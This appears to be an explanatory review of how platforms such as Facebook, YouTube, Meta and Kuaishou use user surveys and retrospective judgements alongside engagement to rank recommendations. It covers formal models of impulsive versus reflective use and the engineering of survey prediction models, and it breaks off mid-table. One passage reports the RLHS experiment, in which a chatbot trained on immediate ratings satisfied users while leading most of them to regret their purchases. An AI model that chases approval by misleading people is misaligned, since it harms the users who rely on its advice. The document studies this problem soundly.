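# Surveys and Retrospective Questions as Measures of What Users Want from Recommender Systems

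## Why platforms ask users what they think of posts

A recommender system is software that chooses which few items, out of a large stock, a particular person will see. Social media feeds, video apps, music services and news aggregators all depend on one. Unlike a search engine, a recommender system usually has no query to work from, so it relies on other evidence of what the person might want, mostly their behaviour. Platforms record what people click, watch, like and share, and rank highest the items each person seems most likely to engage with next. Since the mid-2010s, some platforms have also asked people what they thought of a post and used the answers in ranking.

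### How engagement ranking works

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes the basic design that large systems share. The platform first removes posts that break its rules. A fast, rough filter then cuts the remaining items, which can number in the billions, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. Next, a slower model gives each candidate a ranking score, which determines its place in the feed. Many platforms finish by adjusting the list as a whole, for instance to keep one topic or source from filling the screen.

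In an engineering post, Facebook (2021) explained its ranking score with an invented user called Juan. Since Juan last logged in, his friend Saanvi has posted a video of her morning run, and a Page he follows (a public account, often a publisher's or a company's) has posted an article about the best way to view the Milky Way. For every such post, Facebook's models estimate the probability that Juan will like it, comment on it, share it and so on. They work from the type of post, its age, Juan's past dealings with whoever posted it and much else. The system then combines the estimates in a weighted sum:

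V = w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + wₖYₖ

Each Y is the predicted probability of one action, each w is the weight given to that action, and V is the ranking score. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Juan has a 30% chance of liking the video and a 1% chance of sharing it, compared with 10% and 8% for the article. If a like counts 1 and a share counts 5, the video scores 0.35 and the article 0.50, so the article goes first. If a share counts only 2, the scores are 0.32 and 0.26, and the video goes first. The predictions about Juan are the same in both cases, so the order depends on how much a share is worth compared with a like, and counting more likes and shares does not determine that. Facebook asked people which interactions they found meaningful and which posts were worth their time, and used the answers to set the weight of each prediction.

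The actions in this sum are usually called engagement, which covers any recorded action on an item, including time spent looking at it. Platforms have good reasons to rank by engagement, since behaviour is far more plentiful than any other evidence and people do, on the whole, spend time on what matters to them. Jonathan Stray, interviewed in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*, pointed out that engagement ranking is good for long-term retention, meaning whether users come back. Someone who returns for months or years is probably getting something out of the product. Predicted clicks, shares and likes remain the main target of feed algorithms, according to *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025).

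### What a click leaves out

People sometimes like a post out of politeness. In 2013 the researcher Karrie Karahalios studied how 40 people understood their Facebook feeds, and many of them complained of too many baby photos. They would click "like" on a friend's photo out of obligation, then immediately hide the post, hoping to see fewer of them. TIME's *How a controversial feature grew into one of the most influential products*, which covered the study in 2015, noted that ordinary users couldn't know how Facebook interpreted the two conflicting signals.

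Clicks, views and likes are imperfect measures of what users want. The Next Web (2015) reported that a Facebook manager compared the feed to doughnuts, which people will nearly always eat if someone brings them, even though they might have preferred something else. Deceptive headlines can attract clicks because readers have to choose before knowing what the article contains. Behaviour can also understate interest. TIME reported in 2016 that Facebook had found posts that people wanted at the top of their feeds but did not necessarily want to "like", such as one from someone mourning a death.

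Time spent is also a flawed measure of satisfaction. If older people read more slowly, as Stray and colleagues suppose in one example, a platform that uses reading time to measure satisfaction will overestimate theirs.

Economists call what a person's behaviour suggests they want a revealed preference, and what the person says they want a stated preference. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) apply both terms to social media feeds in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*. Economists generally give more weight to revealed preferences, and Stafford gives the usual reason in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*: people say they would pay more for healthy food and then order the cheap burger. Stafford thinks this reasoning is only partly right. Stray, Luke Thorburn and Pri Bengani went further and argued that we cannot learn what someone wants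 by watching their choices, according to *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI. That seems too strong if it means that choices carry no information. A safer claim is that the same click is consistent with several accounts of what the person wanted.

Asking users afterwards can help because they then know what they got. Someone who has read an article, for example, can say whether it was worth opening. This answer is a retrospective judgement, which is an evaluation of an item or a period of use once it is over.

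Because of this mismatch, Stray and colleagues treat ranking as a case of AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to act on the intentions of its designers and users when nobody can specify the right action for every case. No engineer can write "valuable to Juan" as a formula, so the platform has to pick something measurable instead, and optimisation then widens any gap between that measure and what is valuable to Juan. Similarly, once test scores decide which pupils move up, teachers teach to the test, and the scores become a poorer guide to learning. This effect is usually called Goodhart's law.

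The choice of stand-in also affects which values a feed favours. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* argues that engagement ranking favours short-term, individual values such as enjoyment and novelty. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, which links technology research with policy, wants platforms to aim for "long-term user value" instead. Its *Better Feeds EU Policy Brief 2025* (2025) describes this as outcomes that match users' "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences", and its *US Policy Two Pager* (2025) adds that platforms need evidence other than engagement, such as surveys, to find these out. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, dispute the broader premise that satisfying preferences gives recommender systems a coherent justification.

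Surveys are also subject to Goodhart's law, since an answer is another proxy for what a person values. Stray and colleagues nonetheless regard predicting survey answers as an emerging alignment method, provided that platforms keep checking the predictions against users' actual answers.

### Surveys, controls and random samples

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) sorts the measures that platforms use into six classes. It draws on a day-long workshop with 18 participants from universities, a research institute and seven large platforms.

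| Class | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Whether people choose to use the platform again | Daily active users |
| Engagement | An action on an item | Click, comment, watch time |
| Quality metric | A score for an item that does not depend on the viewer | Spam score |
| Item-level survey | An answer about one specific item | "Is this item worth your time?" |
| User-level survey | An answer about a person's overall experience or attitude | "Which of the following have you experienced on your YouTube homepage today?" |
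| User control | A setting or button that changes what the person will see | "See less like this" |

The 2023 YouTube question offered options such as too many "clickbait" videos and too few videos from new channels. These answers concern the whole page, so engineers cannot trace them to any one video, but they can reveal experiences that scores for individual items miss. For example, whether a comment amounts to harassment may depend on the history between two people, which an automated classifier does not have. In a user-level survey across Facebook and Instagram, Meta has asked people about bullying, misinformation and other bad experiences in the previous seven days.

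Surveys and controls differ in who starts the exchange and what follows. Their wording can be the same, since platforms have used "see more" and "see less" for both. According to Meta's transparency site, a Facebook user who presses "Show less" temporarily lowers the ranking score of that post and of posts like it. With a survey, the platform decides whom to ask and when, and it uses the answers mainly to train a model of posts and viewers in general. Cunningham and colleagues count the like button as engagement and not as a control, because other people can see a like and because it does not directly set what appears in the feed.

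Surveys have a statistical advantage because platforms can choose whom to ask. On many platforms, a small fraction of users produces most of the engagement. At most a few percent use any ranking control other than following accounts, and a 2022 Facebook analysis estimated that users gave negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Counts of likes and hides therefore miss people who enjoyed a post, or were irritated by it, and scrolled on. Organised groups can also skew engagement data, for example by coordinating to report an opponent's posts.

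A random sample of viewers includes people who rarely like or comment on posts. This reduces the bias that arises when users choose whether to give feedback, but doesn't eliminate it, because people can ignore the question. Asking users can also clarify what an action meant. Cunningham and colleagues imagine a user who likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys. The user might like the artist, the dress or the awards.

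Surveys produce little data because a platform can question only a tiny share of viewers without becoming a nuisance. Several platforms therefore train a survey prediction model, which estimates how any user would have answered about any item. YouTube does this under the name "valued watch time". Five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they were already using item-level surveys.

### Facebook's "worth your time" question

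Facebook's public posts about its surveys span more than a decade and show how the question developed. When the company launched its News Feed in 2006, engineers scored each type of update largely by intuition. A photo might be worth 5 points and joining a group 1. Facebook added the Like button in 2009 and replaced the formula with machine learning around 2011. In August 2014 it began paying people to rate their own feeds.

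By July 2015, according to TIME, this "feed quality panel" consisted of 30 contract workers in an office park in Knoxville, Tennessee, and about 700 reviewers elsewhere in the United States. A typical panelist scored 60 stories a day from their own feed on how interesting they were, using a scale of 1 to 5. Panelists also rearranged the feed into the order they would have preferred, which let Facebook measure how far its ranking was from theirs. They wrote paragraph-long explanations of why they liked or disliked certain posts, and the News Feed engineers often went through these at their weekly meetings. In January 2016, MarTech's *Facebook's Human News Feed Raters Are Now Working Worldwide* reported that the panel had expanded beyond the United States.

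Alongside the panel, Facebook surveyed ordinary users in much larger numbers. In one format, it showed people two stories and asked which they would rather see. *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories* (Tas and Chiraphadhanakul, 2015) reports that people said they wanted to see viral hoaxes less than other posts. Such hoaxes can still collect many shares and comments, which Facebook would normally take as a sign of interest. Facebook began to move a viral post down when enough of the people it surveyed preferred something else.

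Until February 2016, Facebook used survey answers mostly to check its ranking and to correct it in particular cases. That month, it made them part of the ranking score. Zhang and Chen (2016), in *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories*, reported that Facebook was asking tens of thousands of people a day to rate stories from one to five stars in answer to "how much did you want to see this story in your News Feed?" The feed now combined the probability that a person would want to see a story near the top with the probability that they would click, like, comment on or share it. Zhang and Chen warned that Pages might lose traffic if their stories drew more clicks than their ratings justified.

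A narrower question followed in August. Raters scored stories from "really not informative" to "really informative", and Facebook used the scores to predict how informative each user would find a story (Xu, Lada and Kant, 2016, *Showing You More Personally Informative Stories*). By October 2017, Facebook's description of its ranking included this prediction, along with the chance of a comment and the expected reading time (Nieman Lab, 2017).

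Facebook was therefore following an established practice when it announced the survey "Is this post worth your time?" in April 2019. On 16 May, Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin (2019) said in *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* that the answers would help to rank links, and Facebook extended this to photos and videos in August. Companion surveys asked people who their closest friends were, how much a particular Page interested them, and how important a particular group was to them. In July 2020 Facebook extended the approach to unwanted content, using surveys together with hides and reports to predict what a person would rather not see. The "worth your time" question differed slightly from the old star rating, because a person may want to see a post and still decide that it wasn't worth the time it took.

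In April 2021 Facebook widened the programme again. Gupta announced in *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* that it would test asking people whether they found a post inspirational, and whether they wanted more or fewer posts on topics such as cooking, sports or politics. It would also look at posts with many angry reactions and ask people what they wanted less of. That September, all users got a more prominent X for hiding a post, which is a user control rather than a survey.

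Gupta also explained why the company wanted survey answers when it already had likes and comments. She wrote that the survey approach "largely occurs outside the immediate reaction to a post" and so gives a fuller picture of what people value. If so, the answers are closer to retrospective judgements than to reflexes. However, Gupta did not say how long after seeing a post users were asked about it, and "largely" means that some answers may have been immediate reactions.

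Meta's current disclosures are harder to interpret. In June 2023 the company published 22 "system cards", plain-language descriptions of its ranking systems, along with a list of the signals and predictions behind Feed. In *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram*, Clegg (2023) wrote that no single prediction is a perfect gauge of value, so Meta combines predictions based on behaviour with others based on surveys. Meta says on its transparency site that Feed uses over 100 prediction models, and it sorts the most used into three groups by how well they indicate that a post will be valuable. The second group includes "How likely you are to find the post worth your time", along with separate predictions for a like and for a comment. The first group, which Meta tends to use most often, consists mainly of predictions about behaviour such as clicking, sharing and watching.

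The system cards that Meta updated in June 2026 do not mention the question. Neither *Facebook Feed AI system*, which covers posts from friends and followed accounts, nor *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, which covers suggested posts, lists a survey answer among its predictions. The omission is weak evidence that Meta has dropped the survey, because Meta presents these lists as only "some of the significant predictions". The card for its short-video product, *Facebook Reels AI system*, also has no entry for a new model built on user surveys, although Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) had announced five months earlier, in January 2026, that the model was helping to select videos there.

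## What theory says an answer can reveal

Survey answers are scarce, so they are worth collecting only if they contain information missing from a platform's plentiful records of behaviour. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, work out when that is the case. They model a person scrolling through a feed on a platform that wants its users to be as happy as possible but can see only what they do. They compare this platform to a party host who keeps refilling a bowl of potato chips for a guest who may be hoping that someone will take it away.

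### Two selves in one session

Kleinberg and colleagues treat each user as two decision-makers. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. "System 2" is reflective, looks ahead, and knows that the impulsive self will sometimes take over. Four quantities determine what happens:

- **v** is the average value of an item to the reflective self, as long as it still wants more.
- **W** is what the person would gain by spending the same time on something else.
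- **q** is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self wants another.
- **p** is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the person moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

At the start of a session, the reflective self wants to be there, and each item brings a net benefit of v − W. This lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the person can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. Until then, every further item brings no benefit and costs W in lost time. This overrun lasts for p/(1 − p) items on average. Adding the two parts gives the mean session length, T, and the mean net utility, S, which is the benefit to the reflective self after subtracting the value of the time:

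T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. If S would be negative, the person stays away, and both T and S are zero.

Suppose W = 1, v = 2.2 and q = 0.5. With p = 0.2, the mean session is 2.25 items long and net utility is 2.15. The platform then changes its ranking, and the mean session grows to 3.5 items. If the change raised p to 0.6, people still want only two items on average but see 1.5 more than that, and net utility falls to 0.90. If it instead raised q to about 0.69, people want 3.25 items, and net utility rises to 3.65. Platforms usually judge such changes by an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users the new version and compares them with everyone else. A test that measured only mean session length would show the same improvement in both cases.

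The full distribution of session lengths would not help, because p and q affect it in the same way. Swapping their original values, so that p = 0.5 and q = 0.2, leaves the probability of every session length unchanged but lowers net utility from 2.15 to 0.50.

In this model, a platform that maximises session length can leave its users with no net benefit. Suppose it can raise p by making its content more moreish, without changing anything else. Sessions get longer as p rises, and people keep coming as long as S is not negative, so the platform will raise p until S reaches zero. In the example this happens at p = 0.71, with a mean session of 4.4 items. The harm from the 2.4 unwanted items then cancels the benefit of the two wanted ones. If p rises any further, people quit altogether, so the platform's engineers would see engagement climb steadily and then collapse.

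But moreishness isn't always bad, since the content that hooks people is often more enjoyable. Suppose value rises with p, so that v = 2.2 + p. Net utility then increases from 2.40 at p = 0 to a peak of 2.57 at p = 0.29, where the mean session is 2.4 items. Up to that point, engagement is a good guide to what users want. Session length keeps growing until p = 0.8, where the mean session is six items and net utility is zero.

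Engagement can also mislead when users are not acting on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content with the longest sessions is not the best content, it must either be more moreish or hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per item. A long series of instructional videos does the latter when one short video would have been enough. They also prove that if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility.

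### A test that uses satisfaction surveys

Kleinberg and colleagues' simplest remedy is to survey users whenever the platform changes something. If the changes that raise engagement tend to lower satisfaction, the platform should rely less on engagement. They also derive a test that doesn't require changing the feed. The platform asks people after a session how satisfied they are, and checks whether satisfaction rises or falls with session length.

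To see why this is informative, take a session of t items, of which the person wanted the first k. Its net utility is on average vk − Wt. The platform cannot observe k, but the model gives the probability of each possible split:

q^(k−1) (1 − q) × p^(t−k) (1 − p)

Replacing one unwanted item with a wanted one multiplies this probability by q/p. A long session therefore probably happened because the person wanted more if q is larger than p, or because they couldn't stop if p is larger.

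When p and q are equal, every split is equally likely, and the expected number of wanted items is (t + 1)/2. Each additional item in the session then adds an expected v/2 to satisfaction and subtracts W, so satisfaction rises with length only if v is more than 2W. When q is larger than p, satisfaction rises at every length if v is above 2W; if v is lower, it may fall at first but eventually rises. When p is larger than q, satisfaction falls at every length if v is below 2W; if v is higher, it may rise at first but eventually falls.

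The earlier example shows the difference:

| | p = 0.2 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean session length | 2.25 items | 3.5 items |
| Mean net utility | 2.15 | 0.90 |
| Expected utility of a 1-item session | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Expected utility of a 2-item session | 1.77 | 1.20 |
| Expected utility of a 3-item session | 2.58 | 1.13 |

With p = 0.2, people who stay longer are better off. With p = 0.6, the second item adds nothing and the third does harm. Sessions of eight or more items then leave people worse off on average than if they had never opened the app. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, a platform that sees satisfaction rise and then fall can conclude that its content is valuable but also very moreish, and might help users limit their time.

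The result depends heavily on what the question measures. The answer has to account for the time spent, as it does with "was this worth your time?" If people report only their enjoyment, the term Wt disappears and longer sessions will always look better. The answer also has to describe the session as a whole. Someone who rated the average item instead would give longer sessions lower scores even with p = 0.2, from 1.20 for one item to 0.89 for two and 0.86 for three.

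A good result on this test doesn't mean that longer sessions would be an improvement. Suppose that padding out the instructional videos, where p = 0, raises q from 0.5 to 0.75 but lowers v from 2.2 to 1.4. The mean session doubles from two items to four, while net utility falls from 2.4 to 1.6. Satisfaction still rises with length among the new sessions, because people want every item they watch. The platform would notice the harm only by comparing average satisfaction before and after the change.

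Real users also differ more than the model allows. Someone with a free evening may watch longer and mind it less, so long sessions could get better ratings for reasons unrelated to the content. Comparing long and short sessions by the same person would be safer.

### Wanted time and actual time

A platform can also ask people how much time they wanted to spend and compare the answer with its own records. In the model, people want 1/(1 − q) items, and anything beyond that is overrun. If they wanted two items and consumed 3.5, the overrun is 1.5 items, so p/(1 − p) = 1.5 and p = 0.6. This assumes that people can report their earlier intentions accurately.

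The overrun is a form of regretful use, meaning use that a person afterwards wishes they had avoided or cut short. Kleinberg and colleagues warn platforms against minimising regret, which is more useful for diagnosing moreish content than as a target. Regret is zero when nobody visits. In the example where value rises with p, eliminating regret means setting p to zero, which gives users a net utility of 2.40. A higher p gives them 2.57, even though the average session then includes 0.4 items they didn't want.

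A platform can learn something about the reflective self from behaviour if it looks beyond session length. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest counting how many people visit at all, since longer sessions among fewer visitors point to moreish content. Another method is to suggest a break and see how many people leave straight after it.

*Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) models each choice as a mixture of a System 1 decision and a System 2 decision. It proves that when behaviour meets five conditions, choices alone reveal both systems' preferences and how much weight each system has. In theory, then, researchers could learn these preferences without surveys. Whether people's choices in a feed meet those conditions is an empirical question. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views mostly reflect fast, reactive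 responses, especially where people click and view a great deal.

Users might also try to steer the algorithm themselves. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, studies a user whose reflective self decides whether to open an item and whose impulsive self decides how long to stay. Suppose a tempting item holds her for ten minutes and a more rewarding one for five. To get an algorithm that maximises viewing time to favour the rewarding item, she has to refuse the tempting one more than half the time, giving up whatever she would have gained from it. Shirali proves that this is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. For everyone else, the algorithm's goal prevails. Even a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to register disinterest, makes steering much easier. This is an argument for giving people a direct way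 to state a preference, though it supports a "see less" button as much as a survey.

### Separating enrichment from temptation

The models so far are about how long people stay. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, are more interested in what people choose, and they use ratings to correct for impulse. In their model, every item has two attributes for each user. Enrichment is the value that the person really wants from it, and temptation is its immediate pull. Both affect what people choose and how they rate it, but with different weights:

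choice score = c × enrichment + (1 − c) × temptation

feedback score = f × enrichment + (1 − f) × temptation

The person picks the available option with the highest choice score and gives higher ratings to items with higher feedback scores. Anwar and colleagues assume that f is larger than c for everyone, reasoning that people reflect more when they rate something than when they choose it.

Suppose c = 0.25 and f = 0.75. A documentary with enrichment 8 and temptation 2 has a choice score of 3.5 and a feedback score of 6.5. A gossip video with enrichment 3 and temptation 9 has a choice score of 7.5 and a feedback score of 4.5. The person watches the gossip video first but rates the documentary higher. If the platform knows both scores and both weights, it can solve two equations to find each video's enrichment and temptation. If c and f were equal, the ratings would add no information beyond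 the choices.

In practice the platform doesn't know the weights and has to estimate them from the same data, so errors in the weights carry over to its other estimates. If people actually gave temptation equal weight in their ratings, a platform that assumed f = 0.75 would estimate the gossip video's enrichment at 5.25 instead of 3.

Estimating enrichment is only part of the problem, because people may ignore what is good for them. Anwar and colleagues report that one of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which is nearly four hours long, from Netflix's DVD service, returned it unwatched four months later, and eventually saw it on a 15-hour flight. They therefore try to maximise the enrichment of what people consume, not of what the platform recommends. They prove that with full information the best strategy is to recommend, at each step, the item with the highest expected enrichment after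 allowing for the chance that the person will do something else instead. Someone who might otherwise gamble online should get a lively science show, because a dry lecture wouldn't hold their attention. A student avoiding exam preparation might be better off with the lecture, because they are likely to give up on it and go back to studying.

This strategy requires the platform to have information about what a person does elsewhere. Anwar and colleagues assume that the platform can detect when someone has left for another activity, and that brief surveys can establish how enriching such activities are on average. They also assume that the appeal of these activities follows a known statistical distribution and is unrelated to how enriching they are. They note that the model suits YouTube or Netflix better than a social feed, where people consume most posts as soon as they appear.

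Anwar and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with 1,000 users and 250 items. It produced more enrichment than ranking by clicks, by ratings, by enrichment alone or by temptation alone. When the platform's items were more enriching than the alternatives elsewhere, ranking by clicks did better than ranking by ratings because it kept people from leaving for those alternatives. This is a reason not to build a feed on survey answers alone. A second test used real film ratings from the website MovieLens, but the researchers had to reconstruct the choices from the dates of the ratings, and they assumed that temptation did not affect the ratings at all. Both tests therefore show that the method works if people behave as the model assumes, but not that people actually give enrichment more weight when they rate.

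### Choices made on poor information

These models explain bad choices by weak self-control. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective self has an accurate idea of what a visit to the platform will bring, and Anwar and colleagues' users choose according to the actual qualities of each item. But people also choose badly because they don't know what they are getting. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) treats false beliefs and inconsistency over time as separate reasons why choices can fail to match preferences. Someone who eats at a doughnut shop may like doughnuts best, may have planned to eat at the vegetarian café and given in on the way, or may wrongly believe that the café is closed.

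Misleading headlines are the standard example in a news feed. In August 2014, El-Arini and Tang announced in *News Feed FYI* that Facebook would show fewer posts whose headlines urged people to click without telling them much about the article. Such posts got many clicks, so the ranking moved them up. But when Facebook asked people what they preferred, 80% of the time they chose headlines that helped them decide, before clicking, whether to read the full article.

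That survey was about headlines, not an article that someone had just read. To find the offending posts, Facebook looked for behaviour that suggested disappointment. If people clicked a link and came straight back, or if many clicked but few liked the post or commented on it, they had probably not found what they wanted. Two years later, Facebook's *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (2016) reported that Pages still relied on such headlines and that users still asked for clear ones. The company then categorised tens of thousands of headlines by whether they withheld necessary information or exaggerated, and used them to build a system that recognises common clickbait phrases.

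Asking readers after they finish an article is a more direct way to find this kind of disappointment, but a poor rating alone doesn't show what went wrong. The reader may have been misled, or may have known the article was junk and opened it anyway. An honest headline would help the first reader but do little for the second. To distinguish them, a platform could ask a follow-up question, for example whether the person would have opened the article under an accurate headline.

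A question asked after reading can reveal a problem with an article only if the reader has discovered it by then. Someone who believes a false article will probably find it informative and worth the time, and so rate it more highly.

An experiment with shopping chatbots shows how large this effect can be. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 200 people tasks such as buying a television with 8K resolution. The participants couldn't see the products' features and had to ask a chatbot about them. They rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Half used a chatbot trained to earn high ratings at the end of the conversation. The other half used one trained on ratings that took the simulated outcome of the purchase into account.

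| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Users first rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one had led most of its users to regret their decision. Among that chatbot's users, Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between immediate satisfaction and how well people had done.

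Participants in this experiment always learned whether their purchase was right. Someone who reads a false story in a feed may never learn that it was false, so asking a day or a week later will help only if a correction has reached them by then. Platforms need evidence from outside the survey, such as fact-checks, to detect falsehoods.

### Whose judgement counts

Even an accurate answer is useful only if the part of the person that gives it is the right judge of what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's "actual" preferences, and the impulsive ones as an obstacle. Tool designers have adopted the same view. *Compass* (2026), for example, presents a video feed that repeatedly asks users about their "reflective preferences" and corrects the recommendations when their behaviour conflicts with those preferences.

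Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to this way of thinking, which is common in behavioural economics. They argue that it treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that nobody has explained how this inner agent reasons or why its preferences should be consistent. In one of their examples, a field experiment, workers chose a snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, even though the delivery time was the same. The time of day is a poor reason for wanting a different snack next week, so the choices look inconsistent, but the inconsistency doesn't show whether the healthy or the unhealthy choice is the mistake.

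Even with better reasoning, a person's choice might still depend on how the options are presented. Infante and colleagues describe Joe, an ordinary man who is more likely to take the cream cake in a cafeteria if it stands at the front of the counter. They then imagine "SuperReasoner", who is like Joe but has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. They see no reason to assume that the cake's position would not affect SuperReasoner's choice.

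*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the economists' approach by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns how well a person's preferences fit together, not the reasoning behind them. This defense doesn't require anyone to believe in an inner rational agent, so it answers the psychological objection. But it leaves the snack problem largely unsolved, because someone who always wants the apple and someone who always wants the Mars bar are both consistent.

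Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy companies sell the same product at different prices, a customer who picks a more expensive tariff because the pricing is confusing has made a mistake, since we can safely assume that people prefer to pay less. A click on a misleading headline is similar, because the reader was wrong about a fact and would usually agree once they learned the truth. Watching six videos instead of two is closer to choosing the Mars bar. The viewer may have made no factual error, and the judgement that six was too many is one of their two conflicting attitudes. A survey answer therefore deserves more weight when the user is correcting a factual error than when they are judging that they overindulged.

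Reflective judgements also change with time. In *Repenting Hyperopia* (2006), Keinan and Kivetz asked 69 students how they felt about a winter break. Those asked about the break that had ended a week earlier mostly wished they had studied, worked or saved more, while those asked about the previous year's break mostly wished they had enjoyed themselves, travelled or spent more. Regret about too much self-control was even stronger among 24 alumni looking back 40 years. In another study, 63 travellers and park visitors recalled a time when they had chosen between work and pleasure. On a seven-point scale, regret about choosing work averaged 2.0 for decisions from the past week and 3.4 for decisions at least five years old, while regret about choosing pleasure fell from 2.2 to 1.4. Keinan and Kivetz attribute this to guilt fading while the feeling of having missed out persists or grows.

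These samples are small, and each group judged different events, so the older decisions that came to mind may have been more important. Missing a trip also differs from missing an hour of scrolling, and few people seem likely to wish in 40 years that they had watched more short videos. Still, people who take a survey at the end of a session are probably answering when their guilt is strongest. If platforms treat that answer as the person's real preference, they are choosing one moment of reflection over others.

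Anwar and colleagues describe the decision as one about which "self" to serve, and suggest that platforms could let users choose at the start between the paper's system and one that ranks by engagement. They predict that users would always choose the paper's system, because it better serves the self that makes the choice. The weakness of this proposal is that a calm choice at sign-up lets the reflective self decide. Platforms could reduce the problem by letting people change their minds later, including in the middle of a session.

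## How survey answers become a ranking signal

A platform that wants to rank by people's judgements has very few of them. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, shows a satisfaction question on about 0.5% of video views, and that users answer fewer than 2% of these prompts. That yields fewer than 100 answers per million views, so the survey prediction model has to predict the missing answers.

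### From a question to a prediction

The platform first has to decide what to ask. A video can match someone's interest in football and still waste their time, so "does this match your interests?" and "was this worth your time?" will favour different videos. The platform also has to choose the answer options. Several participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had found it hard to get anything but a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. "Worth your time" is an easy standard to meet, and in practice the answers did not separate videos that were somewhat worth it from those that were very much worth it. YouTube once addressed this by offering one negative option, "not good", and four positive ones, up to "absolutely outstanding".

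Some platforms test several wordings of a survey question and look for one whose answers agree with their existing measures of quality. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company settled on asking whether a post was "good for the world" because the answers tracked its measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can use this method to find a harmless-sounding question that justifies a controversial change. A survey chosen this way is weak evidence that users independently want what the platform had already decided to do.

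*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public account of the remaining steps. The Meta researchers built a ranking signal from a question about whether people would return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. They first tested the question in half-hour interviews with eight people, asking what it meant to them, which video they had in mind and how they had decided on a rating.

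The platform then picks viewings at random and shows the prompt. Bakhshi and colleagues sampled from all recommended videos, including those people had skipped. Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. This ensures that people have seen enough to judge, but the model gets no survey answers about videos they rejected at a glance. Behaviour already identifies many of those videos, so the loss may be small.

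Meta and Kuaishou both ask users about a video almost immediately. Meta's survey covers the screen right after the video and includes a playable thumbnail to remind people what they are rating, though they can skip the survey. Kuaishou's appears at the bottom of the player while the video is still running, and users can answer with one tap. Asking this soon means people don't have to rely on memory, but it leaves them little time for second thoughts, so the answers are unlikely to capture regret that sets in an hour later.

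Engineers weight the survey answers to correct for differences between people who respond and those who don't, and usually reduce the scale to a yes or no. Bakhshi and colleagues counted the top two of five options as positive and the bottom two as negative, and dropped the neutral answers, which had made the model 2.3% worse at telling positive from negative. Binary labels make training easier but lose some detail. "Likely" and "very likely" become the same label, so the model learns to find videos that people would rate favourably, but not to distinguish the ones they would love.

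The last step before ranking is to train the survey prediction model. Its inputs are things the platform knows about every viewing, such as the predicted chance of a like, the topic of the video and the person's past dealings with similar ones. Bakhshi and colleagues used logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total z into a probability:

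p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the model has only two inputs: the chance that a person will watch to the end and the chance that they will hide the video. From the survey answers it has learned

z = 0.55 + 0.5 × (chance of finishing) − 30 × (chance of hiding)

A user has a predicted 80% chance of finishing a prank video and a 6% chance of hiding it, compared with 50% and 1% for a video on bicycle repair. From these two behavioural predictions, the model gives the prank video z = −0.85, or a 30% chance of a good survey answer, and the repair video z = 0.50, or 62%. Fitting the model to survey answers determines how much a hide counts relative to a finished video, which behaviour alone could not establish.

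These predictions are rough. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. At that level, the model is a poor guide to how a particular person will answer, but it is more useful for choosing among many videos. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, about 64% of the videos in the top tenth by prediction would get a better-than-average answer, compared with 50% of all videos. Several platforms also found that the same model worked better for some subjects or users than for others, for example better on cats than on politics or the reverse, and might need extra survey data where it did worse.

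### Adding the prediction to the ranking score

The simplest way to use the prediction is to add it to the weighted sum as one more term. Suppose the platform gives a finished video a weight of 0.5, a like 1 and a share 5:

| | Prank video | Repair video |
|---|---|---|
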